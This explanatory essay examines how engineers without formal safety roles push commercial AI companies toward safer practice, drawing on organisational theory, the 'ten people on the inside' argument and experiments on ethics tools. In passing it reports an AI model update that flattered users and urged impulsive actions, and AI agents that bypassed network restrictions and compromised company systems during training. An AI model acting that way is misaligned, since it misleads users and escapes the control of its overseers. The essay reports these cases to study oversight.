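# How safety-minded engineers change practice from inside commercial AI companies

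## Engineers inside commercial AI companies and what they can influence

Most AI products come from commercial companies, and most of the people who build them have no formal responsibility for safety. Some of them still worry that their products might give dangerous advice, leak private data, treat some customers worse than others or, with the most capable systems, act outside human control. They can try to change how their employer works without being in charge of it.

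Here, a rank-and-file engineer is an engineer or researcher who builds AI systems but has no formal safety role and no authority to stop a launch. A commercial AI company is one that develops or deploys AI for revenue and was not founded mainly to make AI safe. The engineer hopes to improve safety practice, meaning the routines that lower the chance of harm, such as testing before launch, monitoring, incident review and published documentation. How much one engineer can improve these routines depends a good deal on how companies make release decisions.

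### A failure two weeks before launch

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that answers customers' questions about their health insurance. Two weeks before launch, an engineer on the team reads some test conversations in Spanish and notices that the assistant sometimes says a policy covers a treatment when it does not. She tries two hundred more questions and gets five wrong answers of this kind. The assistant had passed every test required for launch, but all of them were in English.

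When an engineer reports a problem to her manager before a launch, someone has to decide whether to launch anyway, and it is not always obvious who. The product manager probably proposed the date. According to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on social workers' roles in the technology industry that draws on earlier interview research, product managers decide which user problem the team takes up next and in what order it builds features, and they are accountable for whether the release has the intended result. They do this mostly through influence, without formal authority over the engineers. If the engineer and the product manager disagree, the decision usually goes to a director or vice president who manages both of them.

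Large companies also have committees that review launches. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that approves the release of models. Applications built on those models, such as an insurance assistant, would go through separate expert risk reviews and launch forums, with a different group of people.

The people who decide also have their own targets to meet. Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch products, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. On a team like that, a delay counts visibly against the product manager this quarter, while the wrong answers harm customers later, and perhaps nobody will ever trace that harm back to the team.

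One such decision is unusually well documented because it went badly. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update generally did well in standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company launched the update based on the user data. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

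OpenAI's rules allowed some tests to block a launch, but those tests mostly dealt with malicious users trying to do direct harm. Tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception were used more to track progress. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems. The testers therefore had only an impression to weigh against quantitative results. It is hard to say whether a measurement of their own would have changed the decision, because some of them were worried about tone and style rather than sycophancy, and the account is the company's own, written after a public embarrassment. Still, the insurance engineer, with five wrong answers in two hundred, is better placed than they were, provided that somebody with authority agrees that her result should count.

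### What a safety team can require

She may next think of the company's responsible AI team. Responsible AI is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related harms. An ethics owner is an employee whose job is to get other teams to address these issues in their products. Much of the research on "AI practitioners" mixes ethics owners with rank-and-file engineers, so the difference is easy to miss. Ethics owners have a mandate to raise problems but usually cannot change the product, which the engineer can do even though nobody has asked her to look for such problems.

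Teams with a mandate to work on AI ethics can also lack the power to carry it out. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) summarises communication researcher Sanna Ali's interviews with 25 technology employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI initiatives, at companies with at least 6,000 staff. Product teams could decline to work with the ethics team, or consult it too late to make more than a few of the necessary fixes. When the ethics team asked to delay a launch, the manager in charge sometimes refused.

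Those interviews are more than three years old, and some companies now have more formal reviews. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one such system. Employees answer a few factual questions about a new generative AI product, and software routes them to the requirements that apply. A product gets a closer review if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's example of the first is a system that prioritises access to healthcare, so the insurance assistant might well qualify. In the year to June 2026, the company handled nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and more than 450 closer reviews. Responsible AI "champions" work inside product groups alongside division-level leaders. A council of corporate vice presidents, led by the company's president and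 its chief technology officer, sits above them.

Meta has partly gone the other way. Human risk assessors there once had to approve product updates before they could reach billions of users. Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained describe a newer process, in which the product team fills in a questionnaire, usually receives an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements, and then verifies for itself that it has met them. Human review is no longer the default, but remains available for new kinds of risk or when the team wants it. According to the documents, Meta expected to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Meta disputes part of this description. In *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, a company representative says that humans remain in control of risk decisions, but confirms the questionnaire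 and the instant answer. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, says in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI does a first pass in most cases while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel problems. By then, Meta had cut an unspecified number of jobs in its risk organisation, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*.

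After this kind of change, a rank-and-file engineer has fewer specialists to take a problem to, but her own team makes more of the judgement, and whoever fills in the questionnaire largely determines what any reviewer will see. Answering a dull question on that form accurately may do more than sending an impassioned message to the ethics team.

An engineer also can't count on the ethics team staying where it is. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models.

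In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish between warning, asking and stopping when they examine who inside an AI organisation can actually halt a system. The insurance engineer, like many ethics owners, can only warn people and ask for a delay. The power to stop a launch generally belongs to senior managers or a review board, and even there it may exist mainly on paper. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which AI developers describe their safeguards, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The promise is part of its policy on the most advanced models and would not cover a wrong answer about insurance. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that such a power is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

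### What the engineer controls and what she has to ask for

By the time anyone asks for approval, though, the team has already made many decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of possibly hundreds, and that the earlier ones include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Engineers make many of these decisions themselves or supply the facts that others use to make them. Early design choices are also hard to undo. Surveys of software practitioners cited in *Building and Governing AI Systems* found that architectural choices were the leading source of technical debt, the accumulated effects of expedient decisions that later limit what a product can become.

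The engineer can do quite a lot as part of her ordinary work. She can write Spanish questions for the tests that run on every new version. She can change the code to send coverage questions in Spanish to a human agent, and add logging so that wrong answers show up after launch. She can record the weakness in the product's documentation. She can object in a design review, or decline to approve a colleague's change until it passes the new tests.

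She has to ask for other things, such as two more weeks, computing power to retrain the model, another team's time, a launch without Spanish, a delay or cancellation. What she can do without asking can change. Sending Spanish-speaking customers to a human agent might take her an afternoon, but if it doubles the call centre's load, it becomes a budget question for somebody else to decide. Timing also matters, because three months earlier she could have raised the lack of Spanish tests in a design review, when it would have taken almost no work to fix.

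An engineer who has to ask for a change has some leverage. If her skills are scarce, her manager will not want to lose her. If colleagues share her concern, her manager will find it harder to dismiss it as one person's anxiety. She also knows the system in detail, often better than the people deciding.

That last advantage has limits, because the people closest to a system may see a problem first without recognising it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and evaluations and compromised parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

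Her weaknesses mostly concern money and status. Technology companies commonly pay part of a salary in shares that the employee receives over several years, so an engineer who leaves early gives some of them up. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B work visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. The manager whose launch she wants to delay may also write her performance review. These pressures exist even if nobody threatens her. She also risks open retaliation, which means being dismissed, demoted, excluded or threatened with legal action for raising a concern. Even after leaving Meta, two of the former employees who criticised its new review process to Allyn and Bond asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this exposure with the position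 of workers on a Toyota assembly line, any of whom may pull a cord to stop the whole factory without being punished.

### The tactics

Engineers who want to change something have roughly seven ways of going about it.

- Fixing things directly: changing the code, the test or the document as part of normal work.
- Issue selling: winning managers' attention for a problem by choosing how, when, with whom and in what terms to present it, for example as a legal risk and not as a moral failing.
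- Soft resistance: serving one's values in small, deniable ways, such as giving a very cautious time estimate for a feature one distrusts.
- Formal reporting: using an official channel such as an incident report, an ethics hotline or a whistleblower process, which Microsoft says it has updated to address AI concerns.
- Collective action: acting together with other employees through petitions, walkouts, refusals or unions.
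- Disclosure: taking information to a regulator, a journalist or the public.
- Exit: leaving the organisation, quietly or in public protest.

Researchers use "voice" to mean telling people with power in an organisation about a problem or a better way of doing things, in order to bring about change. Issue selling, formal reporting and most petitions are forms of voice. Fixing things directly is not, since the engineer may never tell anyone that she had a safety reason. The tactics run very roughly from least to most visible, but people combine them, and someone can still lose their job over a quiet one. Any of them can leave safety practice, or the employee's ability to improve it, worse than before.

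### What would count as success

Suppose the insurance engineer persuades the company to require that an assistant pass the same tests in every language it supports. That would change policy. It would also change daily practice if teams then ran the tests and held back products that failed them, and it would reduce harm if fewer customers went ahead with treatment that they wrongly believed their insurer would pay for. A tactic can change policy, practice or harm without changing the other two, and researchers call these gaps decoupling. If the engineer instead quietly reroutes the Spanish questions to a human agent, harm may fall with no change of policy.

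The OpenAI case offers evidence of a change in policy, but not of a change in practice or a reduction in harm. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user metrics look good. Evidence of changed practice would be a later launch in which testers' unease delayed a popular model, while assessing harm would require measuring what happened to users. The testers had been right about the update, but the company changed its rules after a public failure, and their warnings may have contributed little to the change.

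Research has concentrated on practice, mostly as people describe it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 relied on interviews and 28 on surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, which involves watching people do their jobs, and two used controlled experiments. Interviews and surveys can show that people think a review process changed their work, but rarely that it made anyone outside the company better off.

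### Which companies

Safety-minded engineers work in three different settings: established companies that add AI to their products, start-ups, and the large laboratories that train the most capable models. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, start-ups had more trouble than large technology companies finding support for responsible AI work, because they put survival first and had no dedicated team. But an engineer at a ten-person company can put her case directly to the founder, while one at a company of fifty thousand may have a review process to use but may never meet the person who decides.

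A lot of the public evidence about dissent in AI companies comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it only partly applies elsewhere. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose, and both now sell AI on an enormous scale. They attract people who already worry about AI, so a concerned engineer is more likely to find allies there, and she can hold management to its stated mission. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, has publicly put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent and said that his company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite him as someone who said this and stayed. An engineer at an insurance software firm would be unwise to expect the same latitude.

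Lessons from failures at these companies probably apply elsewhere more readily than lessons from successes. If OpenAI could put user metrics ahead of expert testers' unease, a company that has never claimed a mission beyond its products could presumably do the same. A success at Anthropic may depend on colleagues and commitments that few other companies have. But Deng and colleagues found that arguments from regulation work especially well in organisations with established legal and compliance departments. A bank or health insurer with no stated mission about AI may still have a compliance officer whose objection is enough to hold up a launch.

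## Theories of how employees change a company from within

A company gives its compliance officer the power to delay a launch, but the insurance engineer has to persuade people who have that power or find changes that don't need their permission. Since at least the 1970s, social scientists have studied how employees do this, though mostly in places like hospitals and universities. They disagree about what usually goes wrong, such as an employee leaving too early or winning a new policy that nobody follows.

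### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways stayed so bad even though customers could easily send their goods by lorry instead. His answer was that the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries first, and they were also the ones who would have complained most effectively. The railway's managers could tolerate the lost business because they could fall back on public money, and they no longer had to hear those customers' complaints.

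Similarly, if an AI company's most safety-minded engineers leave, it loses the people most likely to object to the next launch. Hirschman thought voice works best when leaving is possible but not too easy, because managers listen partly out of fear that the person complaining might go. Loyalty, by which he meant an attachment to the organisation, helps by keeping people there long enough to complain.

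If Hirschman is right, an engineer with other job offers should win more changes than an equally able colleague who would lose her visa by leaving, when both raise the same problems. Objections inside the company should also become less frequent after the most worried staff leave. If neither prediction held, that would be good reason to doubt that his theory fits AI companies. The first prediction is hard to test fairly, though, because engineers with other offers may also be better at spotting problems or arguing about them.

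### Getting managers' attention

Hirschman said little about what makes one complaint more persuasive than another. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, who study organisations, took up that question in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), which introduced the idea of issue selling. Senior managers can attend to only a few of the problems around them. Dutton and Ashford argued that a problem becomes strategically important only when senior managers come to believe that it affects the organisation's performance, and that people lower down can influence that belief.

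In *Moves that Matter* (2001), Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues examined 82 accounts of employees' attempts to change an organization from within. The accounts came from 42 mid-level managers at a nonprofit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. The managers thought it mattered how they packaged an issue, whom they involved and when they raised it. To do these things well, they had to know who had influence, what behaviour was considered normal and what the hospital was trying to achieve.

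The insurance engineer could tell her manager about the five wrong answers in two hundred, and he might agree that they were unfortunate. Or she could wait until the company was bidding for a contract that required service in Spanish, bring along a colleague from sales, and ask for a test that would take two days to build. Dutton and Ashford's theory predicts that she would do better with the second approach, even though the wrong answers are the same. The theory would be wrong if managers responded only to how severe a problem was and how much it cost to fix.

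The hospital accounts aren't conclusive, because the managers were recalling their own efforts, and people who succeed tend to credit their own skill. They were also middle managers, who can get a meeting with senior staff more easily than most engineers can.

Packaging a problem can also backfire. If the engineer presents the model's wrong answers as a legal risk, the legal department may respond by adding a disclaimer, which protects the company but doesn't correct the answers.

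People also decide whether to raise an issue. In *Reading the wind*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997) asked middle managers what made them think it was a good time to do so. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. The problems senior managers hear about therefore depend partly on what people feel safe mentioning, and a manager who punishes bad news may sincerely believe there are no problems to report.

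### Staying without giving in

An engineer may spend years trying to get managers to act on issues and slowly stop caring about the ones they don't take up. Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully wrote about people in this position in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995). Tempered radicals are committed to their organisation and also to a cause that conflicts with its dominant culture. Meyerson and Scully counted themselves among them, as feminists teaching in business schools.

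In their account, tempered radicals make progress through small wins, which are changes modest enough that nobody bothers to fight them. A small win also shows the person who made it who her allies are and how much resistance to expect next time. Small wins are close to the soft resistance described in section one, although they need not be deniable. Tempered radicals also learn to speak the organisation's language without giving up their own, and they keep in touch with people outside who share their cause.

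The main danger is putting off raising concerns. A junior engineer may decide to keep quiet about safety until she has been promoted and has more influence. By then she has spent years defending decisions she disagreed with, and may no longer disagree with them. Meyerson and Scully therefore stress the importance of ties outside the company. If they are right, engineers who keep such ties should go on raising problems for longer than similar colleagues who don't, and small wins should tend to lead to bigger ones. Finding that engineers' small wins stayed small over several years would be evidence against the theory. Meyerson and Scully didn't try to measure any of this. Many people recognised what they described, but that doesn't tell us how often tempered radicals succeed.

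### Changes that exist on paper

Suppose the engineer gets her rule about testing in every language, and the company announces it. Daily work may still change little. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations need outsiders to regard them as legitimate, and can earn this by adopting the offices and procedures that outsiders expect. Some of these would get in the way of daily work if everybody followed them, so managers adopt them, let people carry on much as before, and avoid looking too closely at the results. This is the original account of decoupling, the separation of formal rules from daily work.

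Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that an organisation can also follow its policy faithfully and achieve very little. They called this a gap between means and ends, to distinguish it from Meyer and Rowan's gap between policy and practice. The insurance company would have such a gap if its teams always ran the Spanish tests, but the questions were translated from tidy English ones and looked nothing like what customers ask. Bromley and Powell thought that gaps between means and ends were becoming more common because outsiders increasingly check whether organisations do what they promised. Checking that a team ran a test is much easier than checking that the test prevented any harm.

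Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that practice should differ most from policy where a company adopted the policy to satisfy outsiders and the results are hard to observe. Researchers could test this by comparing safety rules that a company adopted after bad publicity with rules its engineers wrote in response to repeated failures. If teams followed both kinds of rules equally well, and both reduced failures equally, the theory would explain little about AI companies.

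An empty policy may still help the engineer. Once the company announces it, she can ask why her team isn't following the rules instead of asking for a favour.

### Who creates new rules

Meyer and Rowan explained why organisations conform to outside expectations, but not where those expectations come from. Paul DiMaggio addressed that question in *Interest and Agency in Institutional Theory* (1988). He argued that new institutions, meaning rules and routines that people come to take for granted, arise when organised actors with enough resources see a chance to advance interests they value highly. He called these actors institutional entrepreneurs. They have to recruit allies, provide the resources to set up the institution, and persuade others that it is legitimate.

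This is discouraging for an engineer working alone. She can add Spanish questions to her team's tests, but it would probably take a trade association, a regulator or a few large customers to make every insurer expect multilingual testing of every assistant. Researchers have since adapted the idea to employees inside AI companies, whom they call "ethics entrepreneurs".

DiMaggio's claim can easily become circular, because anyone who succeeds can be said to have had enough resources. To test it, a researcher would have to record who backed a proposal, and what resources they contributed, before knowing how it turned out. If a routine spread across the industry from one engineer with no budget or allies, that would be evidence against the claim.

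### Ten people on the inside

DiMaggio wrote about people with considerable resources. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considered what people could do with very few. His post *Ten people on the inside* is about misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. He imagines a company that talks about the dangers of AI now and then but doesn't take this one seriously. Ten of its staff do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

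1. At least one company that builds very powerful AI may well end up like this.
2. Like many start-ups, the company is a "do-ocracy", where people who want to do something can mostly just do it.
3. The ten have little political capital, so they can carry on only while it is easier for the company to let them than to fire them.
4. Their safety measures therefore have to be cheap, and have to make very little work for anyone else. If a measure makes somebody's job harder, the company will undo it.
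5. Some measures that meet these conditions would reduce the risk substantially.

Shlegeris concludes that "ten is much better than zero", at least if the ten are thoughtful about it. He sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. They can build something as complicated as they like if their own team handles the complexity. A system that they run themselves on records the company already keeps might meet the fourth condition, but one that other engineers have to learn would not.

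He also expects help from outside the company, where far more people will be worried about AI. If one careless company is clearly ahead, he suggests that more responsible rivals should perhaps focus on safety research that the ten could use. If several companies are level, he says people at the careless one should focus on stopping it from causing a catastrophe and leave research for the public good to people at other companies. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) later centred its Plan D on a similar small team with limited computing power and little support from the company.

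The ten are better off than most rank-and-file engineers because they have one another, some computing power and a fair amount of freedom in how they spend their time. The insurance engineer may have none of these, but the conditions about cost and friction apply to her at least as strongly.

The argument would be doubtful if safety-minded engineers kept proposing low-effort, unobtrusive measures and their colleagues kept removing them, or if the measures stayed in place but caught no problems.

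### How much ten people could do

Several commenters on *Ten people on the inside* thought that Shlegeris had overrated safety-minded staff. One of them, Rohin, drew on experience at Google and objected mainly to the idea that useful measures can be added without bothering anyone else. Rohin wrote that there are "approximately zero" such measures, because production systems are complicated and anyone adding to them has to bother other people just to learn how they work. Another commenter agreed, adding that most systems barely work, so a change needs to bring some benefit to offset the risk of breaking them.

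Defenders of the argument replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI that the company uses internally. Rohin made an exception for monitoring internal AI use after the fact, without delaying anything. That would make some work for others, but probably not much, and the team could combine it with analysis the company wants. Another commenter suggested looking for safety measures that also improve the product, such as catching jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

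Rohin is probably right that almost everything useful causes some friction. Even the insurance engineer's Spanish questions make work, because whenever the assistant fails one, somebody has to find out why. But Shlegeris only needs the friction to be low enough that nobody bothers to remove the measure. A failed test that doesn't block a release may well meet that standard, though it may also be easy to ignore.

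The commenters also disagreed about computing power. If the company has about a thousand researchers, ten of them would get 1% by headcount. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to say 3% thought the ten could justify more, since much of what they wanted to do would make sense for other reasons too. Rohin guessed 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other research, but thought that people could still do useful safety work with that much. Another commenter compared the 3% with what OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. The team was to get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, spread over four years. The commenter thought that 3% of a company's total computing power was probably more than that, and that OpenAI had not kept even the smaller promise.

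It matters more who the ten are. Rohin thought a very well-selected group might achieve something but ten safety researchers chosen at random probably wouldn't. A defender accepted that at least some of them would need unusual "hustle and political savvy", which fits what Dutton and her colleagues heard from hospital managers. This is a substantial concession, because it limits the argument to groups with some members who are good at office politics, and companies don't usually hire safety researchers for that skill.

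Another objection is that the company might react by no longer hiring people who worry about misalignment, having decided that they cause constant trouble. It might also move its most sensitive work to a small trusted group that excludes them. Either way, the ten would have made things worse for whoever came next.

One reader asked whether the argument implied that fewer people should quit over safety. The reply was that people should usually stay if their company has very few safety staff, although it depends on their skills. At Anthropic, one more person adds much less because many others would try to implement reasonable safety techniques anyway. The reasoning is similar to Hirschman's, since he worried about companies losing people nobody would replace.

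### Whether safety staff make a careless company look careful

Other critics doubt that having ten safety staff is better than having none. They think safety staff lend legitimacy to companies that don't deserve it. A company can point to its safety researchers when it recruits idealistic engineers or tells a government that stricter rules are unnecessary. This would be ethics washing, the use of visible ethics work to gain reputation or avoid regulation without changing products. If the company never lets the researchers delay anything, their main effect may be to help it grow.

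Hirschman described something similar among American officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War. Their colleagues let them play the part of official dissenter, which eased their consciences and made their objections predictable, and so easy to discount. The doubters could also tell themselves that the worse the policy became, the more the government needed them to stay.

People who defend taking such jobs reply that the work is not obviously ceremonial. An employee knows what is happening inside the company, can leave a written record of concerns, and can blow the whistle if the company does something flagrantly reckless. The engineers who make models more powerful may take the dangers more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who worries about those dangers. The company's politics might also change, and it would then help to have people there who had already thought about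 what to do.

Critics reply that most of these benefits depend on the staff eventually resisting, and that people who don't object to current practices may never object to anything. Nobody has a good way to measure how much legitimacy ten researchers lend a company, so it is hard to say who is right in general. An individual engineer can still ask herself what the company would have to do before she objected openly or left. If she keeps revising her answer, she is probably becoming one of Hirschman's official dissenters.

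Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic about his own argument, though for a different reason. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026), he still thinks it reasonably likely that a few employees with cheap techniques will matter, but he is now relatively keener on pushing companies to give up more for safety. He also argues that cost decides what a company adopts only in some situations. If safety-minded staff bargain with the company directly, for instance by threatening to quit, they can pick the measures that add the most safety for a given cost. But a company trying to placate regulators, outside assessors or less well-informed employees will do whatever satisfies those people. It may then matter more whether a request is easy to understand, who likes it and whether anyone can verify compliance.

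### An invented example with numbers

Suppose the insurance engineer can propose one of two things. The first is a cheap check, which runs some Spanish questions on every new version and sends the team a report. The second is a launch gate, which stops any assistant from going out until it passes the same tests in every language. One crude way to compare them is:

value = chance of adoption × share of failures prevented × months the change survives

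A score of 1 is worth as much as preventing every failure for one month. All the numbers here are invented.

| Proposal | Chance of adoption | Share of failures prevented | Months it survives | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | 0.6 | 0.10 | 24 | 1.44 |
| Launch gate | 0.05 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.30 |
| Launch gate after an incident | 0.3 | 0.50 | 12 | 1.80 |

In an ordinary month, the check is by far the better proposal, even though the gate would prevent five times as many failures while it lasted. Then a customer goes ahead with an operation that the assistant wrongly said her policy covered, and a newspaper reports it. If the incident raises the gate's chance of adoption to 0.3, the gate becomes the better proposal, since it only needs a chance above 0.24. But if the incident also makes managers anxious enough to raise the check's chance above 0.75, the engineer should still propose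 the check.

The formula leaves out the engineer's standing. Suppose she asks for the gate before any incident, and that a refusal would lower her chance of getting the check later from 0.6 to 0.4. A refusal would then reduce the check's expected value to her by 0.48. Since managers will refuse the gate 95% of the time, asking for it brings an average loss of about 0.46, which is more than the 0.30 she stood to gain. Her request could therefore backfire even if nobody punished her.

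The formula also treats all failures as equally bad, although a wrong answer about cancer treatment matters more than one about spectacles. It leaves out her own time and any legitimacy the change gives the company. It also assumes that people do what they agreed to. If managers waive the gate whenever a launch date is at risk, the gate might prevent 10% of failures instead of 50%. Its score after the incident would then be 0.36, a quarter of the check's score.

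## Experiments on speaking up and on ethics tools

The chances in that example were invented, and real ones are hard to estimate by watching engineers at work. An engineer whose proposals usually succeed may have chosen a good tactic or may just have a reasonable manager. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives a treatment, such as a vivid story about harm, so a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the treatment. Deng and colleagues' review showed that few such experiments have involved AI staff, so much of the evidence comes from restaurants, business schools and ordinary software development.

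To protect customers, the insurance engineer has to notice the wrong answers, tell somebody about them and get the product changed. Most of the experiments cover only one of these steps.

### Noticing a problem

Engineers often work with data that somebody else collected. A datasheet answers standard questions about a dataset, including why it was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and which uses suit it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked machine learning engineers to think aloud as they examined an unfamiliar set of training data for facial recognition, and gave only some of them a datasheet. Those with datasheets noticed ethical issues earlier and more often. They also relied heavily on the datasheet when working out what an issue involved, which Boyd treats as separate from recognising the issue or judging what to do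 about it.

Both groups thought aloud, so although this may make people more reflective, it can't easily explain the difference between them. But it may have led the engineers to read the datasheet more carefully than they would at work, where they might never open it. A similar document for the insurance company's launch tests would have listed their language as English, but someone would still have had to read that line and think of the Spanish-speaking customers.

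Many practitioners don't look for ethical problems in their projects because they assume there are none. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, sat in on meetings at a technology organisation whose governance team had written responsible AI templates and coached people in using them. Data scientists mostly ignored the templates, and one team filled them in afterwards just to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately replied that the project had none.

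The researchers then built a system that uses a language model to write "sticky stories", short, invented accounts of a practitioner's own product causing severe and surprising harm. In one, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The AI gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and the lift eventually breaks down with him inside.

To test the stories, Nahar and colleagues needed people who were not already keen on responsible AI. Such people rarely volunteer for a study about it, so the researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning models in general. Twenty-nine practitioners each filled in two parts of a Microsoft impact assessment form for one of their own projects, listing whom the product might harm and how. Everyone did the first part without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two sticky stories or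 two plainer ones of about the same length that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

| Group | Minutes on first part | Minutes on second part | New kinds of harm found in second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

People who read sticky stories spent three times as long on the second part as on the first. That slightly overstates the effect, because this group happened to be quicker at the start. On the second part alone, they spent twice as long as the other group. They also found about four and a half times as many new kinds of harm, although this amounts to roughly one extra kind per person. Both differences were much too large to be due to chance. Comparisons between either kind of story and no story are less certain, because the part without stories always came first.

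One participant, who worked on code generation, said at the start that they did not really believe in responsible AI, and spent two minutes on the first part without listing any harm. After reading the stories, they called the stories very implausible but conceded that a coding model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English. The five participants who already championed responsible AI listed much the same harms whichever stories they read. The insurance engineer is already worried, so a sticky story would help her most if she showed it to her colleagues.

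Invented stories can also waste people's time. In a separate check, Nahar and colleagues used a language model to rate 240 stories. It rated 89% of the sticky stories relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the plain ones, because the sticky ones were sometimes too dramatic. A team that spends an afternoon guarding against a far-fetched disaster has less time for Spanish tests. The engineer's five wrong answers are real, so she can build a story around one of them instead of inventing one.

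### Deciding what to do

A professional code of ethics is supposed to help people who have noticed a problem decide how to act. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional body in computing, intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

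Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the others that its culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Many of the dilemmas came from questions that developers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

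The ACM code made no statistically significant difference to answers on any vignette, among students or professionals. It may still have an effect, because with about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment would often have missed a difference of 20 percentage points on a single vignette. On the vignette about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 59% of those who did not. Among students, the figures were 79% and 68%. Gaps of that size could easily be chance in groups this small, but they could also be real. On another vignette, nearly every student in both groups refused to take company code home on a personal drive, so the ACM code had little room to improve their answers.

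McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, and others that found no significant effect.

These experiments suggest that specific facts and stories help much more than general principles. The plain stories in the sticky story experiment fit that pattern, since people mostly skimmed them. But the experiments aren't directly comparable, because Boyd and Nahar's team measured whether people noticed problems, while McNamara's measured what people would do about a problem already described to them. A datasheet might do no better than the code of ethics on McNamara's test.

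McNamara and colleagues did find one hint that a story can affect a decision. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect official tests and pollute less during them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards was willing to build such software, while 12 of the other 44 were. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with.

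### Being one of several people who know

People who notice a problem and decide it matters may still not mention it, particularly if colleagues know about it too. Hussain and colleagues (2019) called this the voice bystander effect, after the older finding that people are slower to help in an emergency when others are present. According to Maryland Smith, the business school where some of them worked, they ran three studies, including an experiment with 163 undergraduates and another with 440 working adults. When several employees knew about an issue, each was less willing to raise it, even after the researchers accounted for whether participants felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good.

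Those last two are the usual explanations for silence, so a company that only reassured its staff might still have the problem. If six people on the insurance team have seen the Spanish transcripts, each may feel comfortable with the manager but assume that one of the other five has already told him.

The manager may still hear about it, because more people could tell him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who alone knows of a problem has a 60% chance of reporting it. If five people know and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is higher than 60% as long as each has more than about a 17% chance of doing so, but it falls to 41% if each has only a 10% chance. Asking people about their own willingness in an experiment can't show which of these chances is more realistic.

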